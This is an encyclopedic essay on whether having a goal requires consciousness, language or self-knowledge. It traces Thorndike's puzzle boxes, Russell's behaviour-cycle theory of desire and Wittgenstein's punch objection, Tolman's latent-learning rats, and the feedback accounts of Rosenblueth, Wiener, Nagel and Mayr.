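# Whether having a goal requires consciousness, language or knowing one's own goal

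## What the question asks

A goal is, roughly, what an activity is for, such as the result that a chess player, a digging dog or a migrating salmon is trying to bring about. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed since the 1890s about what a thing needs in order to have one. Some hold that it must be conscious, or be able to speak, or know what its goal is. Others hold that a thing can have goals without any of these, and look instead at how it controls its behaviour. The dispute spans animal psychology, the engineering of self-correcting machines, the philosophy of mind and neuroscience. Experiments bear on parts of it, but other parts persist because people on different sides use the same words to mean different things.

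Suppose two hungry animals are each in a pen with food somewhere in it. One, the wanderer, moves about at random until it happens on the food, eats, and stops. The other, the route-finder, takes whichever way to the food is open. If a tunnel to the food is blocked, it climbs a ramp instead, and if it has already eaten its fill of that food, it stays put. Which of them has food as its goal?

On almost any theory on which animals have goals, the route-finder has one. People disagree about the wanderer. Hunger starts it moving and food stops it, and on the theory of desire that Bertrand Russell published in 1921, that is enough for food to be what it wants. But food doesn't steer it. If the dish is moved to another corner, the animal wanders just as before until it bumps into the dish. This can be called goal-terminated behaviour, though the term isn't standard. Such behaviour continues until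 some result occurs and then stops, without any representation of that result steering it.

If the wanderer can learn, whatever it did just before eating becomes a little more likely the next time it is hungry in that pen. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this principle the law of effect. After enough meals the wanderer trots straight to the dish, and an onlooker could mistake it for the route-finder. But it has acquired a habit, a learned response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. *The three principles of action*, a paper on how rewards shape behaviour, describes the difference in rats that press a lever for food. When the rats no longer want the food, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, those working from habit keep pressing, while goal-directed rats stop.

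### Two senses of "goal-directed"

A goal here is an outcome at which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not the system reaches it. It is a possible state of the world and need not be anything in the agent's head. *Goals and Targets* (Butterfill, 2021) gives the example of a man who swings a small girl round, making her laugh and breaking a vase. Both the laughter and the broken vase are outcomes of what he did, but only the laughter was his goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. Its journey still has a goal, even though the salmon cannot reach it.

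Many psychologists use "goal" to mean something in the head. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, defines goals as "internal representations of desired states". Senftleben, Frisch and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous goal representations*, observe that their field has no clear definition. According to *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, a goal is usually assumed to be a verbal representation of a future state, but the paper drops the verbal requirement because animals direct their behaviour at the future without words. If a goal is a representation by definition, the wanderer has none, and if the representation must be verbal, the definition rules out goals in every animal except humans before anyone has run an experiment. Treating a goal as an outcome leaves those questions open, which is a good reason to prefer that definition.

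A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect, as a map can put a river in the wrong place. This definition doesn't require the state to be conscious. Okasha calls it a commonplace of cognitive science that organisms and their subsystems contain representations below the level of the conscious mind. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how language models represent future outcomes, likewise holds that a computation representing future consequences need not involve experience. It adds that not every goal-directed response needs such a computation.

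That last remark is true on one common understanding of "goal-directed" and false on another. Okasha's paper shows that two scientific communities use the term differently. Biologists and philosophers of biology have mostly used it in a broad sense: a process is goal-directed if it tends to reach an end state from varied starting points and despite disturbance. The human body keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent in this way, and nobody supposes that this requires thought. Researchers who study animal minds use a narrower sense, in which behaviour is goal-directed only if it is produced by a representation of an outcome, of its present value and of what brings it about. Most experimenters follow the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's definition. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* puts it plainly: the animal combines knowledge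 of what its action causes with the value of the result. The route-finder meets both conditions. It switches to the ramp because it knows what leads to food, and it stays put because it no longer values the food. Okasha thinks the demand for causal knowledge is too strict, and would require only behaviour so flexible that it can't feasibly be explained without belief-like and desire-like states.

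The first community counts an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed, while the second treats it as a hardwired instinct and contrasts it with a rat finding its way out of a maze. The example is standard, but insects do not steer towards the light, at least when the light is a lamp. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024, *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*) filmed insects around lamps in the field and tracked moths and dragonflies with motion capture in the laboratory. The insects flew mostly at right angles to the lamp with their backs tilted towards it, because an insect keeps its back to the brightest part of its surroundings, which for most of evolutionary history was the sky. Beside a lamp, this reflex bends the flight path into a loop and traps the insect. A gust of wind dispersed the circling insects, whereas a process directed at the lamp would be expected to reach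 it despite such a disturbance. If the moth has a goal in the broad sense, it is something like staying the right way up, and gathering at the lamp is a by-product. An observer who infers a goal from where an animal ends up can therefore name the wrong one.

The point at which an animal stops is also an unreliable guide to its goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) use the example of feeding in *Mistakes in action*. The goal of feeding is to nourish the tissues, but nutrients commonly take hours to reach them, and an animal that ate until they arrived would grossly overeat. Instead, a marker for the goal, such as a stretched stomach, ends the meal. Being directed at a goal and stopping are therefore separate properties, and the wanderer has so far shown only that it stops. Hill and his colleagues also object to treating "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as interchangeable, since "having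 a goal" tends to imply a mental state. Their account concerns what organisms do and how it can go right or wrong, and has no conceptual link to intention, consciousness or language.

A person can have a goal in the narrow sense without having it in the broad sense. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then give up or change their minds. Someone who wants a coffee, sees the queue and walks on has acted on a representation of an outcome without persisting.

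Habits suggest that Dickinson's definition may also be too narrow. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, argues that a habitual action fails the definition but is still directed to an outcome. Past rewards built the link between situation and response, and such links exist so that the animal can keep getting those rewards, so the action happens in order to get them. This argument assumes that the purpose of a mechanism determines the purpose of everything it produces. Anyone who rejects that assumption will say that the trained wanderer has no goal, even though its behaviour has succeeded in the past. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher best known for the intentional stance (predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires), would doubt that there is a sharp line between having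 a goal and not having one.

### Consciousness, language and self-knowledge

Three possible conditions for having a goal recur in the literature and are often conflated: phenomenal consciousness, language and explicit self-knowledge. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual contrast: there is something it is like to be a bat sensing the world by echo, but nothing it is like to be a table. An agent has explicit self-knowledge if it has a true belief about what its own goal is.

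Consciousness, language and knowledge of one's own goal are different ideas, and each can be imagined without the other two. A newborn with a stomach ache feels something but has no language and presumably no beliefs about its own goals. For language without experience, the philosopher Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes a robot that computes everything a person computes, and therefore talks, but whose silicon brain supports no experience. He thinks such a robot is conceivable and concedes that many disagree. The robot could also be wrong about its own motives, as people can be. An example of self-knowledge alone would be a machine with neither experience nor speech that stores a target and an accurate record of what that target is, and consults the record when it plans. Whether the record counts as a belief is open to question, and Donald Davidson,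 who argued that only language users have beliefs, would say that it does not.

The more familiar case is a person who has consciousness and language but does not know his own goal. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt every Sunday and sincerely believes he goes out of affection, but stops going the week she changes her will. This suggests that his goal was to inherit her money.

Imagining a case does not show that it occurs in nature. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026), a physics paper that has to decide what an observer is, treats it as obvious that experience occurs without language, both in animals and in people who picture an object without trying to describe it. It leaves to future research whether a system could use language on its own behalf without having any experience.

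Phenomenal consciousness also differs from awareness, meaning the ability to report information or use it deliberately. Block calls something very close to this access consciousness. Information is access-conscious when it is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access consciousness. His everyday example of experience without access is being deep in conversation, then noticing a pneumatic drill outside the window and realising that you have been hearing it for some time. For access without experience, he has to imagine a patient, whom he bases on real people with blindsight. They have damage to the main visual area of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them guess well above chance whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block's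 imagined patient needs no prompting. The knowledge that there is an X in the blind area just pops into his head, with no visual experience of the X.

The distinction matters for goals because of an argument about thirst. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty blindsight patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. (Block allows this some poetic licence, since such patients probably could not make out a glass there at all.) The patient lacks both experience and awareness of the glass, and the missing awareness is enough to explain why the patient does not reach. The example therefore does not show that experience is what lets people use information for their goals. Block accepts that the awareness may be missing because the experience is, but says that this has to be shown. Experimenters usually measure awareness, by asking people what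 they noticed, so a finding that people pursue some goal without awareness supports no conclusion about phenomenal consciousness without a premise connecting the two.

### What "requires" can mean

The claim that having a goal requires consciousness could be about the meaning of the word "goal", like the claim that a bachelor must be unmarried. If so, anyone who says an unconscious thing has a goal is misusing or stretching the word, and we can check the claim by looking at how competent speakers use it.

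The requirement could also be a claim about what goals are, whatever speakers have in mind. Water requires hydrogen in this sense. People used the word "water" for centuries without having heard of hydrogen, but nothing without hydrogen is water. Philosophers who tie desire to experience often make this kind of claim. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which argues that some artificial agents can fare well or badly, acknowledges that some philosophers take desire to require phenomenal consciousness, but finds no such requirement in the most widely accepted accounts of desire.

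A weaker claim is that creatures built like us cannot have goals without consciousness. Block draws a comparison with a computer that runs on water. It stops if the water is drained, even though an electrical computer could carry out the same computations without water. Human brains might likewise depend on experience to pursue a goal, but it would not follow that everything with a goal has experience. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* parodies that inference by arguing that mathematics requires oxygen because all known mathematicians breathe it. Evidence from patients and volunteers can support a causal claim about people, but extending that claim to all possible agents takes a separate argument.

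Finally, "requires" may refer to the evidence needed to attribute a goal. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their view that explaining an animal's action by belief and desire is warranted only if experiments of a specified kind show that the action depends on both. An animal could still have a goal before anyone has that evidence. Okasha points out that the philosopher Ernest Nagel confused how people recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it goal-directed. Nagel rejected the theory that an inner program makes a process goal-directed. His reason was that observers cannot see the program and so must be judging by something else. They may well be, but the program could still be what makes the process goal-directed.

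Heyes and Dickinson were answering Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who had objected that a response might fail the proposed tests and still be a sign of a genuine mental state with content. That is a good objection to the claim that an animal without the right test results has no beliefs or desires, but Heyes and Dickinson had not made that claim. They even give an example in which failing the test would be misleading. Rats that work for sugar solution change their behaviour when the experimenter makes them thirsty instead of hungry, but only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. A researcher who did not know this would expect the change even without that experience and, not seeing it, would wrongly conclude that no desire lay behind the rats' behaviour.

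Even with that cleared up, the two sides disagree about what should count as evidence. Allen and Bekoff wanted to give more weight to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution makes even mindless behaviour look rational in the surroundings it evolved for, so only an unnatural situation can distinguish it from behaviour that is rational. Settling this disagreement would not establish what a goal is.

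## Behaviour that stops at its goal, 1898 to 1932

The wanderer roams its pen until it bumps into food. To do this, it needs only a rule that keeps it moving until it eats and, if it learns, the law of effect. It has to register food when it gets there, but it never has to represent food in advance, even if it learns to reach the food faster and faster.

Suppose an animal can do ten things, only one of which leads to food, and picks among them at random. On average it will need ten tries to get food. If each success doubles the weight of the successful act and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average falls to 5.5 tries after one success, 3.25 after two and about 1.3 after five.

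### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Thorndike studied this kind of learning in experiments published in 1898. He thought most books on animal minds were eulogies based on anecdotes. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which reprints the study, he complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody writes to a scientific magazine, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads at once.

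Thorndike experimented with wooden boxes instead of relying on the stories. He shut a hungry cat, usually less than a year old, in a box about 20 inches long and left food outside where the cat could see it. In box A, a wire loop hung at the front. If the cat clawed or bit the loop, or rubbed against it in the right way, a bolt came loose and a weight pulled the door open. Thorndike timed each escape. A new cat would try to squeeze through every gap, bite the bars and claw at anything loose, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a pause, until it happened to catch the loop.

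Cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out of box A on its first trial. Its next five times were 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds. From the seventeenth trial to the twenty-fourth it never took more than ten seconds, and on the last it took seven. A cat that had understood what the loop did by its second trial should not have needed three times as long on its third. Thorndike thought the first few successes might be entirely accidental. He found that in a couple of the boxes a single success was almost enough for a cat to learn the escape, and he put this down to how naturally the movement came to the cat and how closely the cat attended to it. A sudden improvement is therefore weak evidence that an animal has understood anything.

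In one box, Thorndike opened the door for some cats whenever they licked themselves and for others whenever they scratched, though neither act was mechanically connected to the door. The cats learned to lick or scratch as soon as he put them in. With practice the lick shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue. If he kept the door shut after such a lick, the cat did not try again at once, although it would have if a latch had failed to work. Thorndike said he did not know why. A cat could learn this because release had strengthened the licking, or because it had come to know that licking is followed by release, and we can't tell which from escape times.

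Thorndike favoured the simpler account, in which the pleasure of success stamps in the impulse that led to it and the other impulses fade. Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) quotes Thorndike's 1911 statement of the law of effect, which he called provisional. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become, other things being equal, more firmly connected with that situation and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. The animal's expectations play no part. Daniel Dennett later defended a version of the law as a way of explaining intelligence without presupposing it.

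Thorndike wanted to find out what animals feel, and he defined an impulse as the feeling of doing something, as distinct from the idea of the thing done. So on his account, a cat can be conscious throughout and still have no thought of the result its clawing will bring about.

It is also unclear what result the cats were after. Most of them paid little attention to the food and seemed only to want to get out. But an old cat and an unusually sluggish one hardly struggled until Thorndike had let them out and fed them a few times. After that they tried to escape whenever he put them in. Food seems to have mattered to those two from the start, while escape may have been enough for the rest.

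### Russell's theory of desire

Russell thought that people learn to speak, do mathematics and govern an empire by essentially the same process as Thorndike's cats. He went further than Thorndike and used the pattern of restless activity followed by quiet to define desire.

Russell attacked the view that a desire is an attitude towards something imagined. On that view, the thought of a thing causes both the discomfort of lacking it and the efforts to get it. Russell attributed this view to common sense, but scholars disagree about whose it was. In *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, Najjar reports that the philosopher Anthony Kenny took it to be David Hume's, while David Pears took it to be the one Russell had held in 1918. Najjar suspects that it was either the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong's or a straw man. Russell admitted that he could not refute the view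 by logic, but he offered facts that he thought made it less plausible.

Russell drew partly on psychoanalysis, which had described people who report one aim while acting in ways that bring about another. His own example was punishment. He argued that people have an impulse to hurt those they hate, and so come to believe that those people are wicked and that punishment will reform them. As evidence, he said that the criminal law had always been harsher than a wish to reform criminals would explain.

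His other facts concerned animals. We can tell more or less what an animal wants by watching it, and all we can watch is its behaviour. He found it "an easy step" from there to say that the desire is nothing but a feature of that behaviour. This doesn't follow, because the behaviour may only be our evidence for the desire. Okasha found the same confusion between evidence for a thing and the thing itself in Ernest Nagel.

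Russell's theory starts with what he called a behaviour-cycle. This is a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. An animal desires that purpose while the cycle is in progress.

Russell saw that a river nearly qualifies, since its water keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a hollow it cannot leave. He accepted that animals and dead matter differ in degree here. Because physics accounts for the river's movement, we don't say that it wants the sea, and he allowed that we might stop attributing desires to animals too if we knew more about them.

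Russell argued that an animal can act towards a goal, such as food, without first thinking of it. A bird that builds a nest, lays, sits and feeds its chicks for the first time can't be foreseeing the result. At each stage it simply has an impulse to do the next thing. He concluded that the primitive element in desire is "a push, not a pull". The push is discomfort, which he defined as a property of those sensations and other mental occurrences that cause movements tending to bring them to an end. A pleasant sensation causes no movement, or only movement that tends to prolong it. He could see no way to decide whether discomfort is also a felt quality, so he chose definitions that would hold either way.

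He thought people work in the same way. Someone talking or reading may eat without noticing and stop when no longer hungry. In his view, consciousness usually accompanies behaviour without directing it, and even when it does direct it, the body tends to do what it would have done anyway.

Russell called a desire conscious when it is accompanied by a true belief about what will bring quiet. He therefore used "conscious" to refer to the agent's explicit self-knowledge, not to phenomenal consciousness. He held that all primitive desire is unconscious in this sense.

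It follows that an agent can be wrong about what it wants. Only experience shows what makes a given discomfort stop, so a person has to learn the object of a desire, just as they learn which medicine cures a headache. Mistakes about hunger are rare because everyone has eaten, but Russell expected far more mistakes about erotic desire in people who had seldom or never satisfied it. His most elaborate example is a man whose lover has jilted him. The man really wants revenge but is too vain and civilised to admit it. He feels restless, decides that he wants to travel, and sets off round the world. His belief that he wants to travel produces a real desire to travel, but satisfying that desire doesn't end his restlessness, and he finds the East disappointing. If he then hears that someone has jilted her in turn, he suddenly enjoys the trip, because his desire for revenge has been satisfied.

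The philosopher Peter Baumann explains in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* that, on this view, people have no privileged access to their own desires. They discover their own desires just as they discover other people's, by observing behaviour and inferring what would prompt it.

On Russell's theory, therefore, having a goal requires neither language nor explicit self-knowledge. Whether it requires phenomenal consciousness is less clear. A desire begins with a mental occurrence, typically a sensation, but that occurrence counts as a discomfort only because of what it causes. Russell limited behaviour-cycles to movements that depend on the special properties of nervous tissue. Without that restriction, it would be hard to exclude a machine with an inner state that played the same causal role.

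### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein, Russell's former student, objected with an example. Suppose a man wants to eat an apple, and someone punches him in the stomach so that he loses his appetite. Russell's theory implies that the man had wanted the punch, because it ended his restlessness.

Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, traces the objection to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Remarks* and finds it very powerful. Wittgenstein made a related point in the *Blue Book*. We sometimes say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", but this makes no sense as Russell uses "wish", because whatever satisfies a wish is then its object.

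Russell's definition makes an exception for accidents, and he might have applied it to the punch. But he defined an accident as a mechanical movement caused by purely physical laws, as when an animal falls off a cliff, and physical laws operate in everything an animal does. Griffin imagines a man whose bottle of beer slips from his fingers and smashes. The bottle would have fallen the same way if he had let go on purpose. To call the fall an accident, an onlooker must already know that the man wanted to drink the beer and not to drop it, and the theory was supposed to explain that desire.

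Kenny, in *Action, Emotion, and Will* (1963), raised a similar problem with the exception for new behaviour-cycles. To learn a cycle's purpose, we have to see it completed, and to know that it was completed, we have to know that no other cycle interrupted it. But to identify another cycle, we have to know its purpose, so we would have to see that cycle completed too, and so on without end. Kenny called the definition "wholly unusable". Griffin thinks this argument overstates the problem, because we would only have to notice that a new cycle had started, without knowing its purpose. But he doubts that we could tell even that from movements alone. For example, someone might go to the fruit bowl for a banana, find that they have all gone, and eat an apple. The person has stopped looking for a banana and started looking for an apple, but we couldn't see the change in their movements.

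Appealing to the discomfort that started each cycle does not solve the problem either, because, as Kenny pointed out, the discomfort of wanting a banana would then have to feel recognisably different from that of wanting an apple. That is hard to believe, and it is hard to reconcile with Russell's own claim that people often mistake what their discomforts are for.

Griffin also considers a statistical version of the theory, on which the purpose of a cycle is whatever cycles of that kind tend to end in. This seems to deal with Wittgenstein's example, since searches for apples seldom end in a punch. But it assumes that we can already tell which cycles are searches for apples. It also gives the wrong results for those who usually fail. A police force that hardly ever catches anyone would count as wanting criminals to escape. And since nobody has found the elixir of life, the statistics could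 never show that anyone was seeking it.

Russell had himself used much the same argument against William James. James had held that a person's idea of his dog counts as knowledge of the dog if it can lead him, through a series of experiences, to a "jumping, barking, hairy body". Russell replied with an example in *Theory of Knowledge*, written in 1913. He sets off to look for his dog in the next street and on the way falls into a coal-cellar, into which the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but he can't be said to have known where it was. James would have to distinguish intended results from those that merely happened, and Russell thought James's theory could not do this. Griffin changes the example so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall presumably still ends the search, and Russell's own theory then implies that he wanted to fall into a coal-cellar. It is unclear why Russell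 did not see this. Griffin's best guess is that he thought the exceptions for death, accidents and new behaviour-cycles protected his theory.

Part of Russell's theory can be saved. Baumann points out that a desire may go away without being satisfied, and suggests that it is satisfied only if the discomfort causes some behaviour and that behaviour causes the relief. The punch then no longer counts, because the man's search for an apple did not cause it. But a desire can also be satisfied without being fulfilled. In Baumann's example, Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats a cheese one and is perfectly content, even though she did not get what she wanted. For Wittgenstein, the wish itself determines what it is a wish for, regardless of what later calms the person down. Baumann thinks Russell has no answer to this objection.

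He seems right about Annie but may be wrong about the wanderer. If an animal has only hunger and a rule for stopping, there may be no fact about whether it wanted ham or cheese, in which case a theory that doesn't specify which has left nothing out. Baumann considers reading Russell as a theorist of basic drives but rejects the idea because this was not Russell's aim and he finds the restricted theory of little interest. That reading is more interesting, though, for the question of how little a creature needs in order to have a goal.

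The law of effect suggests another repair. Food makes the movements that led to it more likely, but a punch does not make anyone more likely to look for apples. Russell came close to this idea when he discussed an animal that falls off a cliff and then lies still. He said that one reason we don't think it desired the fall is that an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it. Griffin replies that repetition is neither sufficient nor necessary for desire. A stunned animal may get up and fall again several times, and a mountaineer who wanted to be the first to climb a peak cannot do it twice. This is a good objection to using repetition as the test, but it is less clearly an objection to the idea that learning from success gives behaviour its goal, which philosophers developed from 1988 onwards.

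### Stopping at a marker

Hill and colleagues reject Russell's assumption that whatever ends an activity is its purpose. They claim that organisms start and stop their actions in response to markers, which are physical things that indicate when to act or stop. In feeding, for example, a stretched stomach ends the meal hours before the food reaches the tissues.

Blood clotting shows how an action starts. Its goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss, but platelets, the blood cells that begin a clot, cannot detect an injury as such. An injury exposes collagen, a large protein in the vessel wall, and a receptor on the platelets responds to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along the collagen. This short, constant sequence is much easier to detect quickly than a whole collagen molecule, which contains thousands of amino acids, or the injury itself, since injuries vary endlessly.

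The marker can mislead because it is not the thing it indicates. The same amino acids can be exposed on a fatty plaque in an artery when there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Mimics also produce false markers. For example, some parasitic chicks sing like the young of the birds whose nest they occupy, and the adults feed them.

For Hill and his colleagues, a marker must be either a feature of the thing it indicates or systematically associated with it, and the organism must be able to use it to achieve the goal. A stretched stomach qualifies because food is normally what stretches it. The definition sensibly excludes the punch, which is not systematically associated with having eaten. If a punch ends a meal, the meal has ended too soon, and the goal of nourishing the body remains unmet.

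However, a marker is defined by reference to a goal, so nobody can say that a full stomach marks the end of feeding and a punch does not without first knowing what feeding is for. Hill and his colleagues take the goal from biology, starting from the premise that organisms have survival goals such as nutrition and avoiding predators. Russell had hoped to infer the purpose from the behaviour. The marker proposal excludes the punch by starting from a known goal instead, and it works best where biology supplies a standard of success. It does not help with the man who wished for an apple and was content with a pear, because the pear nourished him just as well and nothing about nutrition explains why he did not get what he wished for.

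Still, the proposal removes one reason for thinking that a creature must represent its goal. A feeding animal stops at roughly the right moment without detecting the state of its tissues, so an animal can stop on time without knowing what it is trying to achieve or being able to tell when it has achieved it. The stretching of its stomach may count as a simple representation, since it can give a false indication of whether food has arrived. But it would represent food the animal has already eaten, not an outcome the animal has yet to bring about.

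### Tolman's rats

An animal with only a stopping rule and the law of effect learns nothing from activity that never succeeds. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that real animals do learn from it. He opposed stimulus-response theory, which explained learned behaviour as connections between incoming signals and outgoing movements. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the subject, gives the favourite analogy for this theory as a telephone switchboard. Tolman caricatured the theory as having rats respond more and more "helplessly" to whatever stimuli reached them. *Place vs. Response Learning* reports that he joked in lectures that it ought to be the "SOB" theory, because something in the organism (O) comes between the stimulus (S) and the behaviour (B).

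In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment with three groups of rats in a maze. All the rats were hungry, as the labels in Tufts' *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* show. Each had one trial a day, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Latent learning of a maze*. One group found food in the goal box every day, and another never did. The third found the box empty for ten days, then found food there from day 11.

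If rats worked like the two-device animal, those whose food arrived late would have no success to learn from during the first ten days. On day 11 they should therefore make about as many errors as the regularly fed rats made on day 1. From then on their errors should fall gradually, as the other group's had.

Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, another textbook summary, describes the results over 17 days. The regularly fed rats made steadily fewer errors, and the rats that never found food improved only a little. The late-fed rats resembled the unfed ones until day 11, then improved sharply on day 12, the first run after they had found food. They did as well as the regularly fed rats, or slightly better according to Ormrod (2008).

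One meal had apparently had as much effect as ten or more. Under Thorndike's law, that meal could strengthen only what the rats had done on the way to it, and on day 11 they were still making many wrong turns. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout of the maze but had made little use of it until food gave them a reason to reach the goal box. Psychologists call this latent learning. The concept distinguishes what an animal has learned from what it does, which a simple theory of strengthened responses treats as the same thing.

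The experiment is strong evidence that animals can learn without an obvious reward, but weaker evidence for a map in the head, because repetition alone might have taught the unfed rats something. Under Thorndike's separate law of exercise, a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation the more often the two occur together. Russell reports an argument by the behaviourist John B. Watson for how this could favour the right path. If an animal keeps trying paths until it finds the one that leads out, it takes that path on every trial and each of the others on only some of them. The same would be true of unfed rats in a maze if each run lasted until they reached the goal box. Repetition would slowly strengthen their correct turns more than their wrong ones, and the food on day 11 might only have made them quicker to use what they had learned. Russell did not think repetition could fully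 explain learning, because animals improve on their second attempt, sooner than Watson's argument allows.

If Tolman and Honzik were right, their rats were much closer to the route-finder than to the wanderer, because they knew their way around before they had any use for the knowledge and used it once they had found food. Tolman set out his alternative to stimulus-response theory in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Man* in 1932. But speeding up when food appears does not show that a rat would slow down if it stopped wanting the food. Outcome-devaluation experiments tested this half a century later.

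## Goals defined by feedback, 1943 to 1977

Food ends the wanderer's search but doesn't influence where it goes before that. Signals from a ship, by contrast, steer a homing torpedo all the way to its target. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used this kind of steering to explain purpose in both animals and machines. If a thing can have a goal simply because of how it behaves, then having a goal doesn't require consciousness, language or self-knowledge, since nobody thinks a torpedo has any of these.

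Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, an introduction to their paper, traces the paper's origins to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The device had to predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

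### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow looked only at how an object and its surroundings affect each other, and ignored what was inside the object. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship.

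Suppose the ship lies 20 degrees to the left of the torpedo's heading. A sensor measures this error, and the steering turns the torpedo left by half of it, leaving 10 degrees. Repeating the process cuts the error to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If the ship changes course, the error grows and the same rule shrinks it again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the signal returning from the target counteracts the error.

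Feedback fails when the correction is too strong. If the steering turned the torpedo by two and a half times the error, an error of 20 degrees to the left would become 30 to the right and then 45 to the left, and the torpedo would miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-following machine that fails in this way and compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

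Feedback need not be continuous. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight, so the frog's position can guide the strike only before it begins. Some feedback involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba simply follows whatever it is reacting to.

On this account, many machines have no purpose of their own. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun has a use, but anyone can fire it at random. The torpedo's purpose, on the same account, is intrinsic to it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites a later argument by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer didn't intend this. Its goal would then differ from the designer's.

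The 1943 paper does draw on consciousness, basing the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. When we decide to take a drink, we select a purpose, and the movements follow without our choosing which muscles to contract. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Yet their general definition depends only on how someone may interpret the behaviour, and they admitted that it was vague. They didn't explain how a purpose defined in this way could also be intrinsic to a torpedo.

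### Nagel's two marks

Ernest Nagel developed the approach in a 1961 book and in lectures in 1977. He wanted to explain what makes a system goal-directed, whether it is a person, an organism that can't have intentions or an inanimate object. Suppes (2012) notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that Nagel set aside the conscious side of purpose as irrelevant to this task.

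Nagel's two marks of a goal-directed system, plasticity and persistence, together make up the broad sense of the term. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means that it keeps to the goal by adjusting internally when something disturbs it. The regulation of water in the blood shows both. The blood may start with too much water or too little, and the kidneys, muscles and skin can all help to correct it. If the person then drinks a litre of water, these organs change their activity again and the level returns to normal.

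A marble in a bowl also seems to have both marks. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if nudged. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, so he adopted a third requirement, orthogonality, from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. The variables that together keep the system at its goal must be independent, meaning that no known law of nature determines one from another.

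Nagel illustrated this with the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the arms can spin at any speed, regardless of the engine's. They regulate the engine only because somebody connected them to it. Nobody can disconnect the marble's position from the force that pulls it back, because the laws of motion determine that force at each position.

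Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure. It also makes goal-directedness depend on which laws we know, a consequence Suppes says Nagel was willing to accept. This seems a serious drawback, since a system could then lose its goal when a physicist discovered a new law. Nagel had anticipated something like this in 1961, when he observed that people before Newton had regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

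### Mayr's program

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought philosophers had gone wrong by reasoning from physics and ignoring biology. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he distinguishes goals from end points. A river reaches the sea, hot iron cools and a falling stone hits the ground, but these processes end where they do because of natural laws, and Mayr denied that they have goals. Russell, by contrast, had found only a difference of degree between a river and an animal.

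Mayr held that a process has a goal if a program guides it towards an end point that the program specifies in advance. The process stops when it reaches that end point. He defined a program as coded or prearranged information, which natural selection produces and learning often adds to. A gosling, for example, inherits a program for following its parent, but experience determines which object it treats as the parent. The program is material and exists before the process starts, so the future doesn't have to cause the present.

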